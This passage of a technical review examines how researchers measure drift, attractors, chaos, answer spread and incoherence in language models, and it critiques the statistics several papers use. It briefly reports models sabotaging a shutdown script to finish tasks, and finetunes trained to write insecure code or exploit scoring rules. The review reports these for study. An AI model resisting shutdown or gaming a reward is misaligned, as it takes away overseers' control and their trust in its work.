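The researchers ran two experiments, both with GPT-4.1 as the reference model. In the first, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns. It had to produce exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while new instructions called for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The researchers reminded it of the original constraints at turns 3 and 6.

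The second experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer deals with an agent for a shop or an airline. The models under test played the customer. In one conversation, the customer revealed a date of birth despite instructions not to. In this experiment, the reminders came at turns 4 and 7, and OpenAI's o1 model judged how well each reply fitted the customer's profile and goal.

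Without reminders, divergence on τ-bench stayed within a fairly narrow band and sometimes fell slightly. This table shows the averages over all turns, without and with reminders:

| Model playing the customer | KL divergence | Semantic similarity | Judge's score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 0.573 → 0.556 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 0.538 → 0.532 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
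| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 0.506 → 0.516 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

Reminders lowered the divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's scores by more. Semantic similarity barely changed, and it fell for two of the three models, so a researcher who measured only similarity would have concluded that reminders do nothing.

For the rewriting task, the researchers estimated the equilibrium by fitting a straight line to the change at each turn:

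D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b D_t

The estimated equilibrium is −a/b. The paper treats a negative slope b as evidence of a restoring force, and all six slopes it reports are negative.

But the slope would be negative even if nothing pulled the model back. Suppose each turn's divergence is an independent random draw around a fixed mean μ. After D_t, the expected change is μ − D_t, so the slope is exactly −1, and the line would explain about half of the variance. The reported slopes are −0.96, −1.01, −1.05, −1.25, −1.43 and −2.44, and the lines explain 28% to 72% of the variance, with an average of 53%. Most of these results look like noise around a constant level. They are still evidence against runaway growth over eight turns, but they don't show that something pulls the model back after a disturbance.

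The estimates are also rough because an eight-turn run has only seven turn-to-turn changes. The slope of −2.44, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, implies that each deviation from the equilibrium reverses and grows by 44% at the next turn, so a value 1 above the equilibrium would be followed by one 1.44 below it. Taken literally, that fit describes an unstable system. The paper reports a consistent downward shift under reminders, but while the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for this model, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

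It isn't clear how much of these levels of divergence is drift. Llama and GPT-4.1 would word even their first replies differently, before either could drift. They also split text into different tokens, so the figures depend on how the researchers match the two vocabularies. Subtracting the first-turn divergence would remove some of this permanent difference. The reference model also receives the test model's earlier replies as context. If those replies have drifted, the reference model's output may partly drift in the same direction, and the divergence will then understate the drift.

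### Where debates end up

An attractor is a region to which runs from different starting points return. Ko and Geiping looked for such regions in debates on 20 topics, from zoos to the death penalty. Their main baseline is self-play, in which two copies of the same model argue opposite sides for 20 turns. (Claude Opus 4.5 ran for only ten, to save money.)

Before comparing debates, they subtracted each topic's average reply embedding from the embedding of every reply on that topic. Without this step, a debate about zoos and one about corporate tax would lie far apart because of their subjects. The resulting embedding represents how a reply differs from others on the same topic.

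The models' average trajectories started close together and then separated. To measure how distinct the end regions are, Ko and Geiping defined a basin separation score for each model A:

S(A) = min over B of d²(A, B) / W(A)

The score for a model A is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by W(A), the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own center. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that the nearest other model is farther away than A's own spread. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

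However, the score can't be below 1. It is the average squared distance between two sets of points divided by the spread of the first set, and that average equals the spread of the first set, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centers.

Two models whose final replies occupied identical positions would still score 2. For example, if each model has one reply at −1 and one at 1, the four squared distances between the sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, and the spread of each set is 1. Four of the eight models scored below 2: Nemotron (1.50), Grok 4.1 (1.55), GPT-4.1 nano (1.81) and Claude Opus (1.84).

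When Ko and Geiping grouped final replies by model, the silhouette score was 0.066. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well points fit their own group. The separation was weak, but stronger than almost any random grouping would give (p < 0.001). A low score doesn't prove that the models' regions overlap. A model with widely scattered replies will score low against a neighbor with tightly grouped ones, and two groups can be spread out in hundreds of directions but separate cleanly in one. Training a classifier to identify the model from its final reply, on a topic the classifier hasn't seen, would test the separation more directly.

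If the regions were attractors in the strict sense, debates on different topics should also end closer together than they began. For three models they did: the spread between topics fell from its first-turn value by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5. The spread grew for the other five, including by 31% for GPT-4.1 nano and 159% for Claude Opus. So most of the models moved to different regions from one another, but each model's debates on different topics did not converge within its region. Ko and Geiping acknowledge this by calling the regions broad and "attractor-like".

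They ran three checks:

- **Roles.** Giving both copies a neutral role, instead of opposite sides, still produced separate regions for each model.
- **Seeds.** Repeating some of the debates with three random seeds led back to similar regions.
- **Encoder.** A second encoder, with 768 numbers per text, preserved the broad layout. It also gave similar figures for how much different models converge when they debate each other.

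These checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from the assigned roles or from chance in a single run. The encoder check is weaker because the second encoder is also from the Sentence-BERT family and may respond to wording in the same way.

None of the checks disturbs a debate and then leaves it alone, so they can't show whether the models return to their usual region. The closest evidence comes from debates between different models. On average, the two models' final replies were 23.6% closer together than their final replies in self-play. Claude Haiku moved an average of 27% of the way along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. A test could replace one model's partner with a copy of that model halfway through and check whether the debate returns to the model's usual region.

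### Whether the regions reflect style or meaning

Subtracting the topic average removes much of what a debate is about but leaves each model's writing style. The regions could therefore reflect style, and several of Ko and Geiping's other results suggest that they largely do.

Late in self-play, GPT-4o mini exchanged thanks and praise with little new argument, Nemotron repeated slogans word for word, and GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased the same template. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself, while Claude Opus turned to symbolic reflection, with phrases such as "Stillness shared". Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols.

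In the clearest case, Grok's supporters and opposers ended close together in the embedding space but kept opposite views on the topic. They would have stayed apart if the embedding had mainly reflected their views.

By other measures, the debates converged in vocabulary while continuing to drift from their opening topic. Across the models, the variety of words in each reply fell steadily. Overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models (1 would mean identical wording), but only to about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. The embedding distance from the opening topic kept growing until the end.

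To separate style from meaning, a single model could rewrite every final reply in the same plain style, keeping the claims, before the replies are embedded. If the regions disappeared, they mostly reflected style, but if they remained, the replies probably also differed in meaning.

### Two models in a loop

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* reports a more literal kind of settling, in which 35 of 50 runs ended in repetition. The researchers connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, both base models (trained to continue text but not to follow instructions). Each run began with a seed sentence, and the models then alternated for 25 turns each. Each model saw only the other's last output and could add at most 50 tokens per turn.

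One run began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended in near-identical sentences, each about liking to visit another local shop or service. The researchers detected such loops by checking whether the cosine distance between consecutive outputs stayed below a cut-off for three steps in a row. This gave a clearer signal than three other measures, including one based on shared words. But they chose the cut-offs by comparing them with runs they had labelled by hand, and they don't report an error rate on new runs. The rule would also miss a two-step cycle, like those Wang and colleagues found in paraphrasing, if the embeddings of its two texts were far apart.

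These runs stayed constant, whereas Ko and Geiping's debates mostly kept moving within broad regions. The set-ups differ enough to explain this. Ko and Geiping used models trained for conversation, gave them a topic and a role, and kept the whole debate in their context. A base model given only a fragment of a list will probably just continue the list.

It is also unclear whether the interaction caused the repetition, since a single base model that keeps continuing its own text may fall into similar loops. Running each model alone with the same seeds and the same 50-token limit would show how much the second model contributes to the repetition. The 15 runs that didn't converge were not necessarily better, since some jumped abruptly to code or lists of numbers.

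### Lyapunov exponents

To measure sensitivity to small changes, researchers borrow the Lyapunov exponent from the study of chaos. Two runs start a tiny distance δ(0) apart. If the distance grows or shrinks exponentially, then after t steps

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) e^{λt}, so λ ≈ (1/t) ln [δ(t) / δ(0)]

A positive exponent λ means nearby runs separate, and a negative one means they come together. In the invented loop at the start of this section, the gap doubles at every step, growing from 1° to 32° in five steps, so λ = (ln 32)/5 ≈ 0.69.

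A positive Lyapunov exponent limits how far ahead a system can be predicted. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the example of weather forecasts, which have a finite horizon however accurate the initial data are. If the prediction error doubles at every step, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

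A system can amplify small differences without being chaotic. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) calls a run chaotic only when the exponent is positive and the run has no repeating cycle. Run B wouldn't qualify because it repeats the same four angles.

### Tiny changes to a prompt

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this sensitivity in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most probable token, and then added a very small random vector to the embeddings of the prompt. They measured the cosine distance between the original and changed runs' hidden states at the last layer, averaged over 16 tokens, and repeated the analysis with sentence embeddings of the text.

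In about 90% of the pairs, both runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. Once one token differed, the texts in these pairs quickly separated because each new token depends on the earlier ones, and the distance jumped and then leveled off. The change was more gradual with sentence embeddings because each embedding combines many tokens.

Jaca and colleagues report that exponential curves generally fitted the distances poorly, and that they couldn't estimate a reliable overall exponent. They therefore also recorded the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens until the two runs first differ. A short time means high sensitivity. This measure is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on an encoder.

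To see how the change spreads, they limited the model's window, the number of previous tokens it could use. When the model could use only the current token, the runs never diverged. With very small windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With medium-sized windows, they never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before the two texts differed. With large windows, which still included the prompt, the runs diverged after a delay.

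Jaca and colleagues interpret these results as signs of chaos, but a simpler explanation also fits, in which small differences don't have to grow exponentially before the outputs diverge. The altered prompt stays in the context, so it shifts the model's probabilities very slightly at every token. Usually one token is much more likely than the others, and the shift makes no difference. Eventually two tokens are almost tied, and the shift determines which one is chosen.

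Changing the size of the perturbation would help distinguish these explanations. If differences grow exponentially, a perturbation one tenth as large should delay the divergence by a fixed number of tokens, (ln 10)/λ. If near-ties are responsible, the average wait before divergence should become about ten times longer, because a shift one tenth as large can only flip near-ties that are ten times closer.

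Such a test would need more numerical precision. Jaca and colleagues estimate the rounding error in the model's internal values at about 0.0005. Most of their perturbations to the prompt measured 0.00035 or 0.0004, and those in the window experiment measured 0.0001. These scales aren't directly comparable, but rounding may have enlarged or erased part of the change. All the comparisons between full runs also come from one small model.

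### Why the divergence levels off

The gap between two runs can't keep growing exponentially in a bounded space. In the invented loop, the gap doubles until it reaches 32° and then rises and falls, because both angles stay between 0° and 60° and so can't be 64° apart. Distances between embeddings are also limited, since two runs that already produce unrelated sentences can hardly move further apart.

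The exponent therefore has to be estimated from the steps before the distance levels off. Over the first five steps of the loop it is 0.69. Over all eight steps it is (ln 16)/8 = 0.35, and over 100 steps it could be at most (ln 60)/100 = 0.04, although the rule hasn't changed. A researcher who averaged over a long run would wrongly conclude that the loop is barely sensitive to small changes.

Cosine distance exaggerates the rate of growth because it grows with the square of the angle when the angle is small. As the gap rises from 1° to 32°, the cosine distance rises from 0.00015 to 0.152, which gives an exponent of 1.38, twice the value for the angle. The exponent has the same sign under both measures, but its size is not comparable between them.

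The height of the plateau depends on the encoder and the prompt. The distance levels off early and at a low value if the encoder places even unrelated texts close together, as the one in the kernel study does. If the prompt allows only one kind of answer, the two runs also stay fairly similar after their wording separates. A low plateau can therefore mean that the model is consistent, or just that the encoder gives different answers similar embeddings.

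### Stable runs that are wrong or repetitive

A model that replied to every message with "Thank you for this thoughtful exchange" would be useless, yet it would pass all four tests of stability. Its outputs would be constant, stay within bounds, recover immediately from any disturbance, and follow the same path from every starting point. GPT-4o mini's late debates came fairly close to this behavior.

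Comparing a model with a reference doesn't remove the problem. If the test model and GPT-4.1 make the same mistake with the same confidence, their KL divergence is zero, and it rises when the test model corrects the mistake.

Sensitivity isn't always a fault. Jaca and colleagues used open-ended prompts, such as a request for a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. Two quite different reviews could both be good. Similarly, two runs on a mathematics problem could differ from the first line and still reach the same correct answer by different methods.

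To interpret a run that settles, researchers need to check for repetition and correctness separately. Measuring the share of word sequences that already appeared in earlier outputs would reveal a loop like the one about local shops. But a wrong answer that the model rewords each time would go undetected, so someone also has to check whether the answer is correct.

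## Spread across repeated samples

Spread is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ from each other. Researchers measure it by comparing the answers' embeddings, measuring their word overlap, or grouping answers with the same meaning. These methods can give very different results for the same answers.

### The variance of the embeddings

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the embeddings of n answers to one prompt, all scaled to length 1, and let m be their mean. The embedding variance V is the average squared distance from the mean:

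V = (1/n) Σ ‖uᵢ − m‖²

Each squared distance expands to ‖uᵢ‖² − 2uᵢ·m + ‖m‖². The first term is always 1, and uᵢ·m averages ‖m‖² over the whole set, so

V = 1 − ‖m‖²

The squared length of the mean is the sum of all n² dot products between answers, divided by n². In n of these products an answer meets itself, which gives 1. The other n(n − 1) average s, the mean pairwise cosine similarity. Therefore

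‖m‖² = [n + n(n − 1)s] / n² = [1 + (n − 1)s] / n

V = [(n − 1)/n] × (1 − s)

Ten answers with a mean similarity of 0.8 have a variance of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same identity on hidden states from successive layers, but its measure is 1 − ‖m‖, which would be 0.09 for these ten answers.

The variance is therefore the mean pairwise distance, 1 − s, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of samples. With s = 0.8, two samples give a variance of 0.10, five give 0.16 and twenty give 0.19. Comparisons between studies with different sample sizes should use 1 − s, which doesn't include this factor.

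Neither version can detect a model that contradicts itself in similar words. Suppose a model answers ten times, and five answers say to withhold a study drug while the other five say to administer it. In Frias's audit, two such instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. At that similarity, if the answers on each side are identical, the variance is 0.02. Ten harmless paraphrases with the mean similarity of 0.861 from Umair and de Ruiter's test would have a variance of 0.125, about six times as large. The ratio is rough because the two similarities come from different encoders. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) uses mean cosine similarity as a consistency score but adds a second measure to catch contradictions that the cosine might miss.

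*Distance Is All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) raises a different objection to the variance, which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the embeddings cancel out and so can't distinguish two tight clusters in opposite directions from answers scattered in all directions. The paper proposes the Radial Dispersion Score, which adds up the absolute differences between each embedding's entries and the mean's. However, this score changes when the axes rotate. Two answers at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) score 2, but the same pair turned by 45° scores 2.83, although the answers are no further apart. The variance also probably rarely reaches 1 in practice, because many encoders give even unrelated texts a clearly positive similarity.

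### Shared words

Nicholson measured spread without an encoder, by averaging the Jaccard overlap between all pairs of answers. The study used five types of prompt, from open-ended requests for advice to strict formatting tasks, and ran each prompt 20 or 30 times. The table gives the mean overlap.

| Model and prompts | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, same prompt | 0.893 | 0.518 |
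| GPT-4o mini, reworded prompts | 0.632 | 0.440 |
| GPT-4o mini, previous answer fed back | 0.971 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same prompt | 0.966 | 0.471 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reworded prompts | 0.789 | 0.403 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, previous answer fed back | 0.910 | 0.632 |

(Nicholson gives the range in the text as 0.44 to 0.97, which overlooks the 0.403.)

At a temperature of 0.7, almost every repeat of a prompt produced a new answer, but it's hard to know how much the meaning changed. One prompt asked for a formal description of the model's favorite city, so two answers could name different cities without either being wrong. Word overlap counts harmless paraphrases as drift, so Nicholson can't be right to call it a conservative lower bound on drift.

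### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, tried to remove differences in wording before measuring anything. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, with a language model as the judge. Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of group k. The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and higher when the model divides its answers among more groups.

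In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also tested a simpler version in which pₖ is the share of sampled answers in group k. This version works on commercial models that don't provide their probabilities. The example below applies it to five invented answers to the question "Which element did Marie Curie name after her native country?"

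| Answer | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Polonium. | None | Starts group A |
| 2. She named polonium after her native country. | Answers 1 and 2 imply each other | Joins group A |
| 3. Radium. | Contradicts answer 1 | Starts group B |
| 4. The element was polonium. | Answers 1 and 4 imply each other | Joins group A |
| 5. Polonium, which she discovered in 1898. | Implies answer 1, but answer 1 doesn't imply the date; contradicts answer 3 | Starts group C |

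The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give ln 5 = 1.61. If the fifth answer had joined group A, the entropy would have been 0.50, so the harmless date in that answer nearly doubles the entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues report a case of this error. When asked when a television service launched, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The algorithm separated the two and wrongly flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

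The algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, which saves time but makes the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the judge matches answer X with Y and Y with Z, but not X with Z. The order X, Y, Z produces two groups and an entropy of 0.64, while the order Y, X, Z produces one group and an entropy of 0. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but say it caused no noticeable problem in practice.

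Their original version uses the model's own probabilities. If a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 before the two Paris answers are grouped and 0.33 after. But their formula for estimating entropy from samples weights every group equally, which would give 1.20 here. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, which gives 0.33.

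The accuracy of the grouping depends on the accuracy of the judge. Kuhn and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human labels more than 92% of the time at ordinary temperatures, but only 61% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, when many answers were nonsense.

### How well spread predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on the probabilities of exact wordings. But if a model wrongly answers "radium" every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address such consistent errors.

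Nguyen and colleagues found that embedding variance outperformed semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.776 against 0.697. They used four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, four sets of science and mathematics questions, and ten samples per question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, semantic entropy was close to chance (0.48 to 0.53) and embedding variance was only somewhat better (0.62 to 0.66). *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) likewise found measures of embedding dispersion "considerably stronger than we anticipated". It calls one of them the Radial Dispersion Score but computes it as the mean Euclidean distance from the center, which isn't Nguyen and colleagues' formula.

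These results support using embedding variance to flag likely errors, but they don't show that it measures variation in meaning. A model's wording may also vary more when its uncertainty is higher, so embedding variance could predict errors even if it didn't distinguish one claim from another.

Small samples also make entropy harder to estimate. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the count-based estimate tends to be too low at typical sample sizes. For example, if a model gives one answer 95% of the time and a second answer 5% of the time, the true entropy is 0.20 nats, but ten samples will all agree 60% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no estimator of this kind of entropy is unbiased in general, so corrections can reduce the bias but not remove it in every case.

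### Ambiguity and indifference

Even answers that truly conflict may not show that a model is incoherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes other than incoherence.

Repeated samples can differ because a question has several reasonable readings and different samples follow different ones. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models often sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish their tasks, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that this behavior, which had looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

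The other cause is indifference. When a question allows only two answers, a model with no preference between them still has to pick one, and weak associations may then determine its choice. In one line of research, models had to choose between saving people from different countries. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to such comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Researchers can test for ambiguity by clarifying the question and sampling again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) did this after sorting questions by the likely cause of the varying answers. Clarification reduced uncertainty most where the likely cause was ambiguity, by 28% to 67% in tests on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, and least where it was a gap in the model's knowledge.

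Ambiguity doesn't always increase spread. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often pick one arbitrary reading of an unclear question and answer it with apparent confidence. Their samples then agree, so the spread doesn't reveal the ambiguity. The study also found that correct answers get higher uncertainty scores when a question has many acceptable answers, which makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect ones.

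### Contradictions on 175 questions

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes by writing 175 short, clear questions that either involve high stakes or have an obviously desirable answer. Examples include whether it's fine to drive home after four beers in two hours, what tools the model has, and what it would do if it found a way to copy itself outside its developers' control. The models can answer at any length, so they can respond that a question is unclear, and doing so every time counts as a consistent position.

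They sampled each model 20 times per question. Claude Opus 4.8 then read all 20 answers together and grouped them into positions. Two answers are incompatible if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both", for instance because their claims or recommended actions contradict each other. The score is the entropy of the groups, computed with the same formula as discrete semantic entropy. The grouping rule is looser, however, so the fifth answer about polonium would join the first, because the date doesn't contradict anything.

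The 16 commercial chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of about 0.06 nats. Entropy is 0.20 nats when one of the 20 answers to a question takes a different position from the rest, so a model would average 0.06 if this happened on three questions in ten and all the answers agreed on the others. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

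Narrow finetunes of GPT-4.1, made by training it further on one narrow kind of data, scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. Researchers use many of these models to study how misaligned behavior arises. One had learned to answer programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. It averaged 0.89 nats, more than the 0.69 of an even split between two positions. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities over 20 samples, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

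Some of this incoherence may come from a loss of ability. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78% in the insecure-code model and to 74% in a model trained to exploit scoring rules, and these two models were also the most incoherent. But most of the other finetunes kept their accuracy and still contradicted themselves more than the commercial models did, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation.

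Graham and colleagues also tried to lower the entropy of the finetunes. Adding reasoning to the training answers reduced it by 0.16 to 0.33 nats in three models, but they remained well above the commercial models. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary data into the training of two models with a political slant returned their entropy to its original level. This suggests that narrow training data is part of the cause, although the evidence comes from only a few training runs.

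### Checks on the judge

The result depends on whether the judge groups answers sensibly. Graham and colleagues reran the judge three times with the answers in shuffled order, and the runs agreed 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller judge, also agreed with the main judge 92% of the time. On 87 artificial sets with known groupings, the main judge made no mistakes, even when only one answer in 20 differed.

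They also compared the judge with an embeddings-only method, which merges answers into clusters until the average cosine distance between clusters exceeds 0.15. Of the 1,400 sets that the judge split, the embedding method split 1,325, or 95%. But it made an average of 6.3 clusters per set, compared with 1.5 for the judge.

Graham and colleagues treat the 95% as support for the judge's splits. The support would be stronger if they had also reported how often the embedding method split sets that the judge left whole. The method finds six clusters in a typical set, so it probably splits most of those too, and a method that split nearly every set would reach 95% whatever the judge did.

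The excess clusters are unsurprising with a threshold of 0.15. In Kotalawala and colleagues' conversations, changing the tone of a message over several revisions moved its embedding by 0.148 on average, and whole replies to an open question can easily differ by more than that. A higher threshold would produce fewer clusters but would also merge more contradictory replies that use similar words.

The experiment has other limits. Graham and colleagues chose the questions themselves and had no independent test of whether a question was free of ambiguity and indifference. They also acknowledge that commercial developers train their models to answer this sort of question consistently, which may favor those models. Both judges are Anthropic models, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. And 20 samples can miss rare behavior. A position that a model takes 1% of the time will be absent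 from 82% of such sets.

The judge's instructions also tell it not to "manufacture contradictions" and describe a lack of contradiction as a common result. This makes a split more credible when it does occur, but it also pushes scores down. For this reason, Graham and colleagues don't claim that the commercial models are coherent, only that some of the incoherence other studies report may come from ambiguity or indifference. (They also dispute error-incoherence, the subject of the next section.)

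### Separating repeated samples from reworded prompts

A model can also change its answer because the prompt changed. To separate this from ordinary sampling variation, Graham and colleagues asked 20 mostly factual questions in three framings each. One was neutral and the others added an irrelevant cue, such as a tip or a threat. They sampled each framing 20 times, pooled the 60 answers and had the judge group them. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

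H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)

G is the group an answer falls into and V is the framing. H(G | V) is the average entropy within one framing, and I(G; V) is the extra entropy that appears when the framings are pooled. Here are two invented models that both answer "yes" 45 times and "no" 15 times:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral framing (yes/no) | 15/5 | 20/0 |
| Tip (yes/no) | 15/5 | 20/0 |
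| Threat (yes/no) | 15/5 | 5/15 |
| Total entropy H(G) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Within framings, H(G \| V) | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Between framings, I(G; V) | 0 | 0.37 |

Total entropy doesn't distinguish between model A, whose answers vary regardless of the framing, and model B, whose answers vary mostly in response to the threat.

In the real data, the commercial models all averaged less than 0.08 nats in total. The insecure-code model averaged 0.54, and the one trained to exploit scoring rules averaged 0.64. Wherever the total was sizable, most of it came from variation within a framing. The part between framings may be even smaller than measured, because random differences between groups make it positive even if the framing has no effect. With two groups and 60 answers, this chance contribution averages roughly 0.02 nats, and it grows with the number of groups. Shuffling the framing labels and recomputing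 would give a baseline for each question.

In the test of framings, models trained on politically slanted data rewritten in the tone of an AI assistant were as stable as the commercial ones, and Graham and colleagues list the rewriting among the repairs that had worked before. This detail doesn't match the main experiment, where the rewriting had no clear effect on coherence.

In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) use embeddings to study how rewording a prompt changes a model's answers. Their measure, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS), is the cosine distance between the embeddings of a model's answers to two prompts with the same intent. They wrote sets of 15 paraphrases for ten tasks, such as explaining a blurred boundary in an MRI scan, and embedded the answers with three encoders from the Sentence-BERT family. Mean distances ranged from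 0.422 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.650 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older and much smaller model.

PBSS compares one answer per prompt, so its results include ordinary sampling variation. Li and colleagues report no baseline from repeating the same prompt. They argue that the differences between models aren't noise because the ranking stays similar across encoders and temperatures. But a model whose answers vary a lot on a single prompt would also rank high with every encoder. The pattern persists at a temperature of 0.2, where sampling adds less variation, so rewording probably accounts for some of the pattern.

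Some of the paraphrases also change what a good answer looks like. They include shifts from formal to conversational tone, new scenarios around the task, and deliberately malformed prompts. A model that matches the user's tone would score as less stable than one that ignores it.

Sampling each wording at least twice would solve the baseline problem. Let μ and ν be the mean embeddings of all the answers a model might give to two wordings. Answers to different wordings have an average cosine distance of 1 − μ·ν. Two answers to the same wording have an average distance of 1 − ‖μ‖² or 1 − ‖ν‖². Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

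½ ‖μ − ν‖²

which is zero if rewording doesn't move the average answer. If repeated answers to one prompt were 0.35 apart, for instance, a PBSS of 0.42 would include only 0.07 from rewording.

Nicholson's word-overlap figures include such a baseline, and they suggest that its size depends heavily on temperature. With distance defined as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, GPT-4o mini's answers at a temperature of 0 were 0.107 apart for the same prompt and 0.368 apart for reworded prompts, so repetition alone accounts for 29% of the reworded-prompt distance. At 0.7, the distances were 0.482 and 0.560, and the share rises to 86%.

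## Incoherence as the share of error due to variance

Spread measures how much a model's answers vary, but not how much that variation contributes to its error. To measure that contribution, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated answers with a known target and splits the error into bias, which comes from a consistent mistake, and variance, which comes from answering differently each time. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

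Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how highly capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They expect the first failure to show up as bias and the second as variance.

### The decomposition

In the simplest case, the answers are numbers and the error is the squared distance from the correct answer. If the correct answer is 10 and a model answers 12 and 16, the squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20. The mean answer is 14, so the squared bias is (14 − 10)² = 16. Each answer is 2 away from the mean, so the variance is 4. The squared bias and variance add up to the average error of 20, and the error-incoherence is 4/20 = 0.2.

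Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the random choice of tokens and, in some experiments, the example questions in the prompt.

For multiple-choice questions, the error is calculated from probabilities. Let f be the probabilities that a model gives to the options in one sample, and let g be the correct option. The error is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln f[g] over the samples. (The printed formula omits the minus sign.) The error is 0 if the model always gives the correct option a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

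Bias and variance both depend on an averaged distribution, f̄. For each option c, let G[c] be the geometric mean of its probabilities across the samples, and let Z be the sum of these means over all the options. Then f̄[c] = G[c]/Z, and

bias² = D_KL(y ‖ f̄) = −ln f̄[g]

variance = average of D_KL(f̄ ‖ f) = −ln Z

error = bias² + variance = −ln G[g]

Here D_KL is the KL divergence, and y gives the correct option a probability of 1. The variance simplifies to −ln Z because ln f̄[c] exceeds the average of ln f[c] by −ln Z for every option. If all the samples agree, the geometric means add up to 1 and the variance is 0. Disagreement makes them add up to less than 1. Here is an invented case with two options and two samples:

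| | Option A | Option B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Sample 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Geometric mean, G | 0.600 | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| Averaged distribution, f̄ | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1 |

The variance is −ln 0.845 = 0.17 whichever option is correct. If A is correct, the error is −ln 0.600 = 0.51, and variance makes up 33% of it. If B is correct, the error is 1.41, and variance makes up 12% of it.

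For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Questions with large errors therefore count for more in the combined ratio. Suppose one question has an error of 0.1, all of it variance, and another has an error of 2.0, of which 0.2 is variance. Their separate ratios are 1 and 0.1, but the combined ratio is 0.3/2.1, or about 0.14.

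Hägele and colleagues also use a version based on the Brier score, which treats the probabilities as coordinates and measures squared distance from the correct answer. This version uses an ordinary average instead of the geometric one. They report similar trends with both versions.

### Models, tasks and samples

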